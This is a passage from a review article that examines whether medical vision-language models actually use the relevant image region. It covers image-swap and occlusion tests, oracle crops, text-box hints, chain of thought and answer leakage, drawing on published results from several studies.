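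ProbMed's paired questions about position give clearer evidence. LLaVA-v1 got both questions right in only 0.14% of pairs, so it must have given the same answer to both almost every time. These models are all old now, but the experiment shows how a model that tends to answer "yes" can score around 50% on single questions without telling one location from another.

### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

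Lotfinia and colleagues changed the image and kept the question the same, unlike ProbMed, so the wording can't be the cause of any change in the answer. They tested eight systems with publicly available weights on 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. Most of the questions (1,852) are about a finding, such as "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?" The other 696 are about whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray accurately.

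Five of the systems are VLMs. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B are general models, and MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B are medical. Two more, MedGemma-27B and DeepSeek-R1-7B, received only the question text, to show what a model can score without the image. The last, RAD-DINO, is an image encoder that reads no text and has a simple classifier for each finding.

Lotfinia and colleagues swapped the image in two ways for every question about a finding. Suppose the original X-ray shows pneumonia and the model correctly answers "yes". In a same-label swap, the new X-ray comes from another patient with pneumonia, so the answer should stay the same. In an opposite-label swap, it comes from a patient without pneumonia, so the answer should change to "no". The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed.

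| System | Changed after opposite-label swap | Changed after same-label swap | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

(Gemma's difference isn't exactly the first column minus the second, because it uses only the questions that Gemma answered every time.)

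LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question it answered, so no swap could change its answers. Mistral's answers changed about equally often after either swap, so the changes did not depend on the finding. The other three VLMs clearly use the image. On 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a collection from a different hospital, every system behaved as before.

About half of the correct answers from these three VLMs stayed the same when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label. A model may keep its answer because it ignores the image or because it misreads the new X-ray, and a low score in the swap test doesn't distinguish between the two. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that the difference in the last column equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measured on the replacement X-rays. Sensitivity is the share of X-rays with the finding that get a "yes", and specificity is the share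 without it that get a "no". Gemma's 30.9 therefore corresponds to an average of about 65% correct on the two kinds of X-ray.

A high score doesn't show that the model found the right region either. The replacement X-rays match the original only in whether the finding is present or absent, and may differ in other findings, medical devices or the view (the direction of the X-ray beam). For example, patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, so a model that recognised the tube could pass without detecting the collapse. When Lotfinia and colleagues kept only the questions for which all three X-rays had the same view, the differences for the four systems that use the image were 16 to 34 points. Those systems therefore respond to more than the view, but they may still rely on medical devices or other findings.

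Removing the image, as Zafar and colleagues do, is less informative than swapping it. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. Gemma declined to answer 1,599 of the 1,852 questions about findings, nearly always because there was "no chest". The three VLMs that use the image answered "no" whenever they did answer. A test that counts changed answers would treat every change from "yes" to "no" as reliance on the image, even though the change may reflect only the model's default answer without an X-ray.

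Lotfinia and colleagues did not test any closed models, such as GPT-6-Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, partly because their confidence analysis needed token probabilities. But the swaps need only the answers, so other researchers could run them on any model.

### How a model scored 91.8% without the image

MedGemma-27B, given only the text, correctly answered 91.8% of the 452 questions from MS-CXR, a data set in which radiologists drew boxes around the evidence for a finding. Radiologists can only box a finding that is present, so the correct answer to every one of these questions is "yes", and a program that always answers "yes" would score 100%. MedGemma-27B scores well because it answers "yes" to 92.6% of all questions about findings. Gemma-4-26B, which did receive the X-rays, scored 4.5 points lower than MedGemma-27B on the questions both answered.

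The advantage disappears when some of the findings are absent. In a second group of 1,400 questions, the correct answer is "yes" for 650 and "no" for 750. MedGemma-27B scored 46.4% on these, below the 53.6% it would have scored by always answering "no". Its balanced accuracy was 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

The X-ray helps only a little, even on questions that require it. On 1,976 such questions, Lotfinia and colleagues found that MedGemma-27B, which had no image, reached a balanced accuracy of 53.0%. Of the models that received the X-ray, MedGemma-1.5-4B scored 57.4%, Qwen3-VL-32B 61.0% and Gemma-4-26B 63.4%.

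Seeing the image gave no measurable help on the sentences from reports. Most of these sentences contain a deliberate error, such as a finding in the wrong place, a device in the wrong position or the wrong severity. Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B scored less than one point above the text-only model in balanced accuracy, a difference within the margin of error. A model that can't find a structure can't be expected to catch errors in its location reliably, but these two did not do measurably better than a model without the image.

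Any test set built from boxes can have the same flaw. VGMED's questions about presence all name something that is in the image, so "yes" is always right. This doesn't invalidate its attention measures, but accuracy on those questions wouldn't show whether a model uses the image.

Radiologists can also score poorly on such a test. Three radiologists read 80 of the MS-CXR images, all of which showed the finding, and scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. LLaVA-Med, which always answers "yes", scored 100%, and the text-only MedGemma-27B scored 83.8%.

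### Hiding the marked region

Lotfinia and colleagues also used the boxes in MS-CXR to run an occlusion test. They covered the marked region with a black rectangle and repeated the question. The causal grounding rate (CGR) is the share of correct "yes" answers that changed.

A black rectangle anywhere on an X-ray might change an answer because it looks strange. To allow for this, Lotfinia and colleagues also hid a rectangle of the same size elsewhere on the image. Irrelevant-mask stability (IS) is the share of correct answers that stayed the same when they did this. If hiding the marked region changes 30 of 100 correct answers and hiding an equal region elsewhere changes 10, the CGR is 30% and the IS is 90%. The difference between the 30% and 10% of answers changed, 20 percentage points, is the best estimate of how often the answer depended on the marked region in particular.

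The second rectangle comes in two versions. One sits in the corner farthest from the marked region and often falls outside the lungs. The other, the matched version, sits in a comparable part of the chest, usually the mirror-image position on the other side.

| System | Changed: marked region hidden (CGR) | Changed: matched region hidden | Changed: corner hidden | Excess over matched region (points) |
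|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% | 4.0 |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 3.5 |

For all four systems, hiding the marked region changed more answers than hiding an equal region elsewhere, by more than chance would explain. For MedGemma-1.5-4B and Gemma, the excess is almost one in five correct answers. For Qwen it is one in 25. (LLaVA-Med changed no answers, and Mistral gave only 25 correct "yes" answers, too few to interpret.)

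The matched comparison is probably too strict for some findings. Pulmonary edema, or fluid in the lungs, usually affects both sides, so a rectangle in the mirror-image position also hides real evidence. The three VLMs kept 42–67% of their correct answers about edema with that rectangle, compared with 73–88% when the rectangle was in the corner. The corner comparison is too lenient, because a black corner disturbs the image less than a black patch in the middle of a lung. Measured against the corner, the excess is 27.9 points for MedGemma-1.5-4B, 27.0 for Gemma and 7.7 for Qwen.

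Most correct answers stayed correct when the marked region was hidden, but they could still have been based on the image. RAD-DINO takes only the image as input and had the largest difference in the swap test, yet hiding the marked region changed only 6.3% of its answers. Its classifiers use a single summary of the whole X-ray, so they can draw on evidence from anywhere in it.

Sometimes the evidence also remains visible. For 176 of the 452 questions, the radiologists had drawn more than one box for the same finding, and Lotfinia and colleagues hid only one at a time. On the other 276 questions, hiding the box changed 37.6% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 29.8% across all 452, although Qwen's rate fell to 13.3%. When the finding is an enlarged heart, a model may be able to infer the answer from the rectangle, which is about as wide as the heart it covers. Hiding the heart changed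 48.0% of Gemma's correct answers about heart enlargement but only 3.0% of Qwen's.

The results vary widely by finding and by X-ray view. Hiding the marked region changed 69.7% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers about edema and none of those about lung opacity. For Gemma, it changed 72.1% of answers on X-rays taken from back to front, the standard view, but only 21.0% on those taken from front to back. Front-to-back X-rays are mostly portable ones of sicker patients, who may have other abnormalities that suggest the same answer. The mix of findings also differs between the two views, and Lotfinia and colleagues did not adjust for this.

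The test leaves out small lesions. The models received images of 224 by 224 pixels, and Lotfinia and colleagues used only boxes at least 50 pixels wide and high. If the X-ray covers 40 cm of the patient, 50 pixels is about 9 cm. The nodule in the opening case would be about 11 pixels wide. Current models are worst at locating targets that small, and these results can't show whether the models' answers depend on them.

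### Confidence is no guide

Lotfinia and colleagues compared correct answers that changed when the marked region was hidden with correct answers that did not. They calculated confidence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token, and found that it was lower for the answers that changed. Users therefore can't rely on high confidence to pick out the well-grounded answers.

| System | Mean confidence, answer changed | Mean confidence, answer unchanged |
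|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| RAD-DINO | 68.7% | 91.2% |

Model confidence may explain this pattern. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, a small loss of evidence can turn the answer into "no", but at 99.9% the same loss may lower the probability without changing the answer. Because the CGR counts only complete reversals, the occlusion test may therefore miss many answers that depend partly on the marked region. Recording how far the probability of "yes" falls would detect this partial dependence.

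Confidence was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Gemma's wrong answers had a mean confidence of 94.0%.

### Radiologists and the same black rectangles

Two of the radiologists in the study, Lisa Adams and Tri-Thien Nguyen, read a separate set of 200 X-rays, half with the finding in question and half without it. Both are co-authors of the paper, but they did not see the correct labels or the models' answers while reading. Nguyen answered 86.0% of the questions correctly and Adams 82.0%, compared with 50.0–73.0% for the eight systems. The three VLMs that use the image gave many false alarms, answering "yes" for 40–49% of the X-rays without the finding.

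The radiologists also read the 100 X-rays that showed the finding, with the marked region hidden. Hiding it changed 38.4% of Nguyen's correct answers and 13.3% of Adams's. The three VLMs were in between, at 20.5–27.7%. Adams was far more accurate than the models but, by this measure, depended less on the marked region.

Several features of the study could have helped the radiologists keep their answers when part of an X-ray was covered. Lotfinia and colleagues told them to give their best judgement from the rest of the image if a rectangle covered the part they needed. The rectangles appeared only on X-rays with the finding, so a reader who noticed this could have answered "yes" whenever there was a rectangle. Readers also saw several versions of each X-ray and might have remembered some of them, although the versions were shown in separate sessions. The large gap between Nguyen and Adams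 may be because one was more willing than the other to infer a hidden finding from indirect signs.

The boxes themselves were another problem. Nguyen and the third radiologist, Sebastian Ziegelmayer, rated a sample of 120 boxes that other radiologists drew for the MS-CXR data set. Ziegelmayer judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, and Nguyen judged that 47 did. Both accepted every box around an enlarged heart, but each accepted at most one of the 15 boxes for edema.

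Hiding the box changed the radiologists' correct answers much more often when the box was good. Nguyen also rated the boxes on the 100 X-rays from the reading study and accepted 50. On those 50, hiding the box changed 28 of Nguyen's 45 correct answers (62.2%) and 11 of Adams's 45 (24.4%). On the other 50, it changed 5 of Nguyen's 41 and 1 of Adams's 45. When the box was in the wrong place or too small, the radiologists could usually still see what they needed.

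The VLMs' results changed much less. On the 50 X-rays with accepted boxes, hiding the box changed 18.9–35.9% of their correct answers, compared with 20.5–27.7% on all 100 X-rays. The models may depend less than Nguyen does on the main location of a finding. But Adams's 24.4% falls within the models' range, and the comparison is imprecise because it includes only 45 answers from each radiologist.

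So in the occlusion test, a changed answer is much more informative than an unchanged one. If hiding the finding turns "yes" into "no" and hiding an equal area elsewhere does not, the answer probably depended on the finding. If the answer stays the same, the model may have answered from the question alone, but it may also have used evidence outside the box, as the radiologists evidently did. The CGR therefore can't measure how many answers are properly grounded, and 100% is not a sensible target for it.

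Editing the finding out of the X-ray would solve some of these problems. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend this for future work because an edited image still looks like an X-ray and has no black rectangle to confuse the model or reveal the size of the heart. Xiong and colleagues already use edited images to select questions whose answers depend on the boxed region. Their method relies on the box being accurate, though, and a faulty edit could leave traces of the finding or remove something else the model was using.

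## Do answers improve when the model is given the correct region?

In the best tests so far, answers got worse when a model saw only the correct region, and often improved modestly when it saw the whole image with the region given as a hint. Chen and colleagues cropped images to the correct region, and all four models became less accurate. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the whole image and gave the box around the region as text, and three of four models gained 2 to 6 percentage points. Neither result settles whether poor localisation causes wrong answers, because cropping removes useful parts of the image and a box can give away the answer.

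### What an oracle test can show

An oracle region is the true region, which researchers take from the annotations and give to the model. If a model answers wrongly because it can't find a nodule, showing it the nodule should correct the answer. If the answer stays wrong, the model may not know what a nodule looks like, which is a failure of semantic grounding, or it may have already found the nodule and misinterpreted it.

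The way researchers supply the region can also change the answer. Suppose the X-ray in the opening case is 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Cropping it to the true box leaves a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, or 0.25% of the image. The patch shows the nodule but no heart, ribs or side marker, so the model can't identify the lung as the left one, which the question was about.

Researchers could instead leave the X-ray whole and add "Region of interest: [640, 300, 690, 350]" to the question. The model then keeps the context, but it could answer "yes" without looking at the image, because the box implies that someone found a nodule there. So neither a wrong answer from the crop nor a right answer with the text box proves whether knowing the location helps.

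### Self-grounding and oracle crops

Chen and colleagues compared three conditions on SLAKE's 1,061 English test questions. In direct answering, the model receives the full image and the question. In self-grounding, it draws a box on the image and then answers from a crop of that box. In the oracle condition, it answers from a crop of SLAKE's annotated box.

The oracle condition crops the image only for the 589 questions about organs, abnormalities, positions and sizes. The other 472 questions, such as those about the type of scan, use the full image. A fair comparison between direct answering and oracle crops therefore uses only the first 589 questions.

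| Closed-ended accuracy on SLAKE | Direct, all questions | Self-grounding, all questions | Direct, the 589 | Oracle crop, the 589 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 70.6% | 84.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.1% | 63.1% | 78.3% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 70.0% | 61.6% | 72.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.1% | 59.3% | 60.9% | 59.9% |

Self-grounding lowered open-ended recall for all four models and closed-ended accuracy for all but GPT-5.1. On VQA-RAD, it lowered both scores for all four. These drops are expected, since the models' boxes have a mean IoU of only 0.11 to 0.24 on SLAKE, and a misplaced crop can remove the organ the model needs to describe.

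Even with oracle crops, which use the correct box, closed-ended accuracy on the 589 questions fell by 0.9 to 18.0 points, and open-ended recall fell by 3.7 to 8.6 points.

GPT-5.5 even scored slightly lower over all 1,061 questions with the true boxes (68.6%, oracle condition) than with its own (70.6%, self-grounding). This may be because models often draw boxes that are too large for small targets, so the crops keep some of the surroundings. Similarly, in *CropVLM* (2025), a network that learned to crop everyday images by trial and error came to choose much larger boxes than the annotated ones, and a box's IoU poorly predicted whether it led to a correct answer.

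### Two versions of one paper

In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues reported the opposite result. Oracle crops improved the answers of all five models they tested, and they concluded that poor grounding was a primary obstacle to trusting such models. Four things had changed by the July 2026 version:

- Most of the models were different.
- Chen and colleagues reran the commercial models, because an earlier evaluation had run out of its usage quota and recorded empty replies.
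- They corrected the program that reads boxes from the models' replies.
- They compared the conditions on the matched set of 589 questions.

They don't say which change reversed the result, and the published numbers only narrow the possibilities. The corrected program can't have affected the oracle crops directly, because those boxes come from SLAKE's annotations. It does affect self-grounding, where an unreadable box meant the supposed crop was the full image. The matched set can't account for the reversal by itself either, because in the July version closed-ended accuracy over all 1,061 questions still falls for all four models, by 0.2 to 11.5 points.

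The reruns had a large effect on at least one model. Between the two versions, Gemini-2.5-Pro's closed-ended accuracy on SLAKE with direct answering rose from 39.0% to 70.0%. If empty replies were the only cause, about 44% of its earlier replies must have been empty (1 − 39.0/70.0). A baseline as low as 39.0% makes almost any other condition look like an improvement. In the July version, the model scores 63.9% over all questions in the oracle condition, which is 6 points below the new baseline of 70.0% but 25 points above the old baseline of 39.0%.

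The smaller losses in the July version are also uncertain. Gemini-2.5-Pro's open-ended recall fell by at least 3.7 points on the 589 questions with cropped images, but rose from 35.4% to 36.6% over all 1,061. The rise must have come from the other 472 questions, for which the model received the full image in both conditions. If the open-ended questions were split evenly between the two groups, recall on the uncropped ones rose by at least 6 points.

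Differences of a few points in open-ended recall may therefore be noise. GPT-5.1's loss of 0.9 points in closed-ended accuracy is also too small to mean much. The other three models' losses of 8 to 18 points are less likely to be noise.

### The box as text

Wu and colleagues also used SLAKE, but they gave the model the full image and added the true box to the text of the question. In a second condition they instead added a description of the image written by an expert-level model, and in a third they added both. The table gives accuracy when the model had to answer in a single word or phrase.

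| Model | Full image | With true box | With description | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91% | 77.95% | 82.00% | 84.35% |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.99% | 78.29% | 82.00% | 85.11% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 82.00% | 84.07% | 82.37% | 85.57% |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 87.37% | 87.28% | 87.56% | 88.50% |

On SLAKE, giving the models the correct box removed about a fifth of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors, a sixth of InternVL3-8B's, a ninth of Lingshu-7B's and none of Hulu-Med-7B's. If the models made these errors mainly because they couldn't find the region, the box should have removed more of them.

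These shares may not be an upper limit. A box can't help with questions that aren't about a particular region, such as those about the type of scan, and Wu and colleagues don't report results for those questions separately. A model may also misread a box if the coordinates aren't on the scale it expects. Qwen3-VL normally uses coordinates from 0 to 1,000, and they don't say what scale their boxes used.

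The descriptions helped the two general models more than the boxes did, but this is weak evidence about grounding because a description such as "a small nodule in the left lung" contains the answer.

The better a model already was at SLAKE, the less it gained from the box. This may be because a model familiar with SLAKE's questions needs the image less. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Anatomical Region-Guided Contrastive Decoding*. They kept the image whole and used the annotated region to steer a 4-billion-parameter medical model as it generated answers.

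The method runs the model twice for each token. One run gives extra attention to the image patches inside the region, and the other shrinks the numbers for those patches to about 1% of their normal size. The method then favours the tokens that become more likely when the region is clearly visible.

On SLAKE, steering the model toward the correct region raised its overall score from 50.0% to 55.1%. The gain came entirely from open-ended recall, which rose from 38.6% to 48.8%, while closed-ended accuracy stayed at 61.4%. After Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on SLAKE, the same steering raised the overall score by only 0.8 points, from 82.3% to 83.1%. The percentages fit a test of 254 questions, so these gains are about 13 and 2 questions. But the fine-tuned model still gained 8.7 points on questions about chest X-rays from MIMIC, a large hospital collection.

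Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested different models, so the difference in their results may not come from using text boxes rather than crops. Open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters received the text boxes, while large commercial models received the crops. The studies also scored answers differently. With direct answering, Gemini-3-Flash scores 84.2% on SLAKE in Wu and colleagues' evaluation, compared with 75.1% on closed-ended and 47.8% on open-ended questions in Chen and colleagues'.

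Liang and colleagues compared formats within one model, and their steering clearly beat cropping. But on SLAKE, cropping also gave their model a modest gain over the plain image, perhaps because the model was already weak and cropping could do less harm. On the chest X-rays, cropping to the centre of the image, which doesn't use the annotation, helped noticeably, while the other ways of marking or isolating the region helped little or did harm. On eye ultrasound, every crop lowered accuracy. So a crop can raise or lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to finding the right region.

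### When the model reasons first

Wu and colleagues mainly studied chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. It usually helps with mathematics and science questions, but all seven models they tested had lower average scores across five medical image data sets when told to reason step by step. The losses ranged from 1.4 points for Grok-4-Fast to 14.3 for Hulu-Med-7B.

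They attribute this to the model first describing what it sees and then reasoning from that description. In the opening case, a model that starts with "the lungs are clear" is unlikely to end with "yes", however well it reasons in between. A model that answers directly avoids this source of error because it doesn't write a description first.

If this is right, a correct box should help more when the model reasons first, and it did. With the box, chain-of-thought accuracy on SLAKE rose by 7.0 points for InternVL3-8B, 7.0 for Lingshu-7B and 9.1 for Hulu-Med-7B. When the same models answered directly, accuracy changed by +4.3, +2.1 and −0.1 points.

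Even so, all three did better when they answered directly with the same box. When the models were given both the box and the description, chain of thought beat direct answering for three of the four, but only by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Wu and colleagues present this as a reversal, but it is better described as a tie.

Poor localisation also can't easily explain all of the accuracy lost with chain of thought. Hulu-Med-7B scores 87.4% on SLAKE when it answers directly but 63.2% when it reasons first, although it has the same images and any familiarity with the questions in both cases. A model trained mostly to give short answers may be bad at reasoning in writing, and the box would then compensate for that weakness rather than for poor localisation.

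Wu and colleagues ran three further tests of how much the answers depend on what the model sees:

- **Blur.** They blurred the images in OmniMedVQA, a large medical data set, by increasing amounts and tested Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B. Chain-of-thought accuracy dropped sharply, while direct answers declined gradually and kept a fair score even under heavy blur.
- **Blank images.** They removed the image or replaced it with a black one. Chain of thought again lost more. Direct answers held up relatively well, which Wu and colleagues call "pseudo-robustness", since a model that scores well without an image must be relying on the question.
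- **Wrong regions.** They gave the model incorrect boxes together with incorrect descriptions, and chain-of-thought accuracy fell severely.

The first two tests show that chain-of-thought answers depend more on the image than one-word answers do. They don't show whether the answers depend on the relevant region, because blurring and blanking change the whole image. Part of the drop may come from refusals. A model that reasons about a black image can decline to answer because there is nothing to see, much as Gemma-4-26B declined when Lotfinia and colleagues showed it a picture of a cat. A model told to reply in one word is more likely to guess, and some guesses are right.

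The third test changed both the box and the description, so it can't measure the effect of a wrong box alone. A false description can lead to a wrong answer by itself. The test does show that these models follow even false hints. This is a problem for any system that writes its own box into the prompt, because most boxes from current models are wrong.

### VGRefine: ignoring the rest of the image

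In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, Liu and colleagues tried to improve answers without giving the model the correct region. Their method, VGRefine, uses the model's attention to decide which image patches matter, then blocks some of the attention to the rest. They tested it mainly on HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, without training the model further.

VGRefine first ranks the model's attention heads by how closely their attention matches the true boxes around the object a question is about. This step uses everyday photographs and no medical annotations. For each new medical image and question, VGRefine averages the attention maps of the top 20 heads and selects the half of the patches with the lowest weights. At layer 16 of the language model, it then sets the attention from the question's tokens to those patches to zero. The other layers work as usual, so information from those patches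 can still reach the answer.

| Closed-ended accuracy | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA | PMC-VQA | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 67.4% | 76.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% | 65.3% |
| With VGRefine | 71.2% | 76.9% | 67.6% | 56.2% | 68.4% |

The improvement is fairly broad. VGRefine raised the average on OmniMedVQA from 71.3% to 74.4%, with gains on six of its eight image types. A version for the 34-billion-parameter model raised that model's average on the four data sets in the table from 67.0% to 70.7%. Liu and colleagues point out that the method adds no medical knowledge, and argue that "such consistent gains would not occur" if visual grounding were not a limiting factor.

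That inference holds only if the gains come from better focus on the relevant region, and the paper's own experiments give reason to doubt this. Average accuracy stayed between 68.1% and 68.4% as the share of patches that VGRefine blocks varied from 30% to 90%. Blocking 30% of the patches should leave many irrelevant ones in place, while blocking 90% leaves only a tenth of the image and should sometimes remove part of a large organ. If the gains came from removing distractions, accuracy should change with the share of patches blocked.

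The flat result fits their explanation if the most distracting patches are always among the lowest 30% and the important ones always in the top 10%. But it could also be flat because almost any disturbance at layer 16 changes the answers in a similar way.

They also varied the number of heads from 1 to 20. The reported averages again vary little, from 68.1% to 68.4%, but they don't match the scores for the individual data sets. Weighting the four data sets equally gives 65.7% with one head and 68.0% with 20, compared with 64.6% without VGRefine. The head that best matched the true boxes therefore added only about one point by itself, and adding heads that matched less well helped more. Averaging many heads may make the map less noisy, but if matching the right region were all that mattered, the best head should have achieved more.

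About half of VGRefine's total gain comes from PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, where it raised accuracy to 67.6%. AdaptVis, which adjusts attention in a different way, also reached 67.6%, and ViCrop, which uses the model's attention to choose a crop, reached 66.7%. Because three different interventions had nearly the same effect, they may share a cause other than better grounding. One possibility is that they change how often the model answers "yes". Scoring questions with "yes" and "no" answers separately would show whether this happened.

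On SLAKE, VGRefine added only 0.4 points, and ViCrop lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 70.9%. Chen and colleagues also found losses when they cropped SLAKE's images.

Two controls would test whether VGRefine improves answers by focusing the model on the right region. The first would block the same number of patches as VGRefine does, but at random. If accuracy rose just as much, focus would not be the reason. The second would block everything outside the annotated region, which should raise accuracy more than VGRefine's own mask does if the region matters. In a small test, clinicians preferred VGRefine's attention maps, but they were judging where the attention fell, so their preference doesn't show why the answers improved.

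### Why a correct crop could lower accuracy

Chen and colleagues think that their oracle crops hurt because they discard context. This is plausible for many medical questions. For example, to decide whether a heart is enlarged on a chest X-ray, radiologists compare its width with the width of the chest, which can't be measured in a crop that fits the heart exactly.

Cropping removes the information needed to answer some questions. A model can't determine whether a lesion is on the left or right if it is given only the lesion, and it can't identify the largest organ in the image if it is given only one. The 589 questions include SLAKE's position and size questions, and Chen and colleagues don't report the four types separately. Losses on such questions don't show whether localisation limits the model on the others.

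A rough calculation shows how many questions the crops would have to make unanswerable to explain the losses. On the 589 questions, GPT-5.5's closed-ended accuracy fell from 84.8% to 66.8%. If it guessed on the unanswerable questions and was right half the time, its accuracy on them would fall by about 35 points, so roughly half of the closed-ended questions would have to be unanswerable (18.0/34.8 = 52%). If it instead replied that it couldn't tell, and the program marked this as wrong, about a fifth would be enough (18.0/84.8 = 21%). The second figure is easy to believe, since position questions are one of only four types. "Can't tell" replies might also explain why the most accurate model lost the most, if it gave them more often than the other models did. Reading a sample of its replies would show whether this happened.

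Another possibility is that crops are unfamiliar to the model. Medical images in training data usually show a whole chest or slice, while a tight crop may be a small rectangle of grey texture. A model could fail to recognise the liver in such a crop even if it contains everything needed for the answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't separate this effect from the loss of context.

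Models often shrink large images before processing them, so a crop of the original can restore lost detail. If the model already receives the image at full resolution, a crop only removes context, as *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) points out for general images.

In *Look Where It Counts*, Tiwari, Naik and colleagues (2026) show how much a crop can help when it adds detail. They used 191 questions about small objects in high-resolution photographs, shrank each photograph to at most 1,280 pixels, and gave Qwen3-VL-8B a crop of the true region along with the full image. On questions about an object's attributes, such as its colour, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 100%. Random crops gave 71.4% and centre crops 68.7%, so the improvement came from showing the correct region, not just from zooming in.

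On questions about the relative position of two objects, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 72.4%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to lost context, but they also say the model still had the full photograph, and the drop amounts to only two questions out of 76. The clearer lesson is that the same region can be decisive for one type of question without helping on another.

This suggests that in medicine, oracle crops are most likely to help with small lesions on large images, as long as the model also receives the full image. SLAKE's annotations are mostly of organs, so the tests by Chen and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues don't measure this well.

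### When the box gives away the answer

A supplied region can also raise accuracy without helping the model see anything. Answer leakage occurs when the hint contains information about the correct answer beyond where to look. With a text box, this can happen in several ways:

- **Presence.** As in the nodule example, the box itself gives away the "yes". If the model receives no box when the nodule is absent, the missing box gives away the "no" as well.
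- **Position.** If the question is "Where is the lesion?", the coordinates are the answer. A box from 640 to 690 on a 1,000-pixel chest X-ray has to be on the patient's left.
- **Size and identity.** The box's dimensions show how large the structure is, and a very large box in the upper left of an abdominal CT slice is probably the liver.

Leakage could explain some or all of the gains Wu and colleagues found. They don't give the exact wording of the text they added, so it isn't clear whether that text named the structure in the box. They also don't say what the model received when a question was about something that wasn't in the image.

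Leakage can't explain the losses in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because it raises accuracy. Crops can also leak the answer, since a crop centred on a lesion suggests that there is a lesion. If that happened, the crops did more harm than the scores show.

Results from Liang and colleagues hint that a good part of such a gain can come without any information about location. When they gave the model only the name of the annotated structure, its SLAKE score rose from 50.0% to 52.0%, compared with 55.1% with the box. On the chest X-rays, the name alone raised the score from 47.2% to 49.6%, and the box raised it to 50.8%. These differences are only a few questions each. On eye ultrasound, the name lowered the score by almost 9 points, which Liang and colleagues think was because many of the labels were clinical abbreviations.

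*Look & Mark* (2025) found that models, even general ones with no medical training, wrote better chest X-ray reports when boxes were drawn around the abnormalities in the image. But the boxes also indicate that the patient is not healthy and roughly how many findings to mention. That information alone should improve the report, even if the model cannot interpret what is inside the boxes.

Researchers can measure leakage by withholding the image. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) did this for a related task, in which a model outlines a lesion with the help of a caption. In one set of colonoscopy images, a simple statistical model given only the words of the captions explained 77% of the variation in lesion size. The data set's creators had derived the captions from the annotations, so the captions revealed much of what the model was supposed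 to work out from the image. The equivalent test for SLAKE would give a model the question and the box but no image. Even without the box's coordinates, Lotfinia and colleagues' text-only model scored 91.8% on questions about boxed findings.

Question design can reduce leakage. *Med-R2* (2026) includes questions such as "Does the red-highlighted region show evidence of" a given lesion, in positive and negative versions. If half of the boxes surround something other than the named lesion, the model can use the box to locate the region but can't infer the answer from the presence of a box.

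### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would give one model the same SLAKE questions under several conditions.

| What the model receives | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Full image and the true box as text | The total effect of the hint, including leakage |
| Full image and a box of the same size in the wrong place | The effect of having any box at all |
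| The true box as text, without the image | How much the box gives away |
| A crop that widens in steps around the true box | How much the answers depend on context |
| A crop of the same size from elsewhere in the image | The effect of cropping as such |

Chen and colleagues propose the last two themselves. If accuracy returned to its original level as the crop widened, lost context would be the main explanation for their results. If it stayed low until the crop was almost the whole image, the models would more likely be reacting to an unfamiliar kind of input.

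The crop from elsewhere has to be chosen to exclude the target, because a random crop may include it by luck. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of crowded general images, GPT-5.4 answered 31.2% of questions correctly when it could request crops, 23.7% when it received random crops instead, and 8.3% when every crop came back black. The benchmark also has a version in which the random crops never include the target. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) likewise uses same-size random patches as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial.

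The scores would have to be separate for each type of question, because a box alone can answer questions about presence and position. Questions about a visible property are a better test. To answer "Does the lesion have a smooth edge?", for example, the model has to look inside the box. "Is the kidney enlarged?" is less reliable, since the box shows how large the kidney is. If the true box raised accuracy on questions about visible properties and a misplaced box did not, that would be good evidence that failing to find the region had been causing wrong answers.

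## Can training on regions improve both the location and the answer?

Training on boxes makes a model much better at locating things in images like those it trained on, and somewhat better on images from other sources. The evidence that it also improves answers is weaker. In the most direct comparison, a model trained on boxes and answers did about as well on the answers as one trained on answers alone.

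### Three ways to train one model

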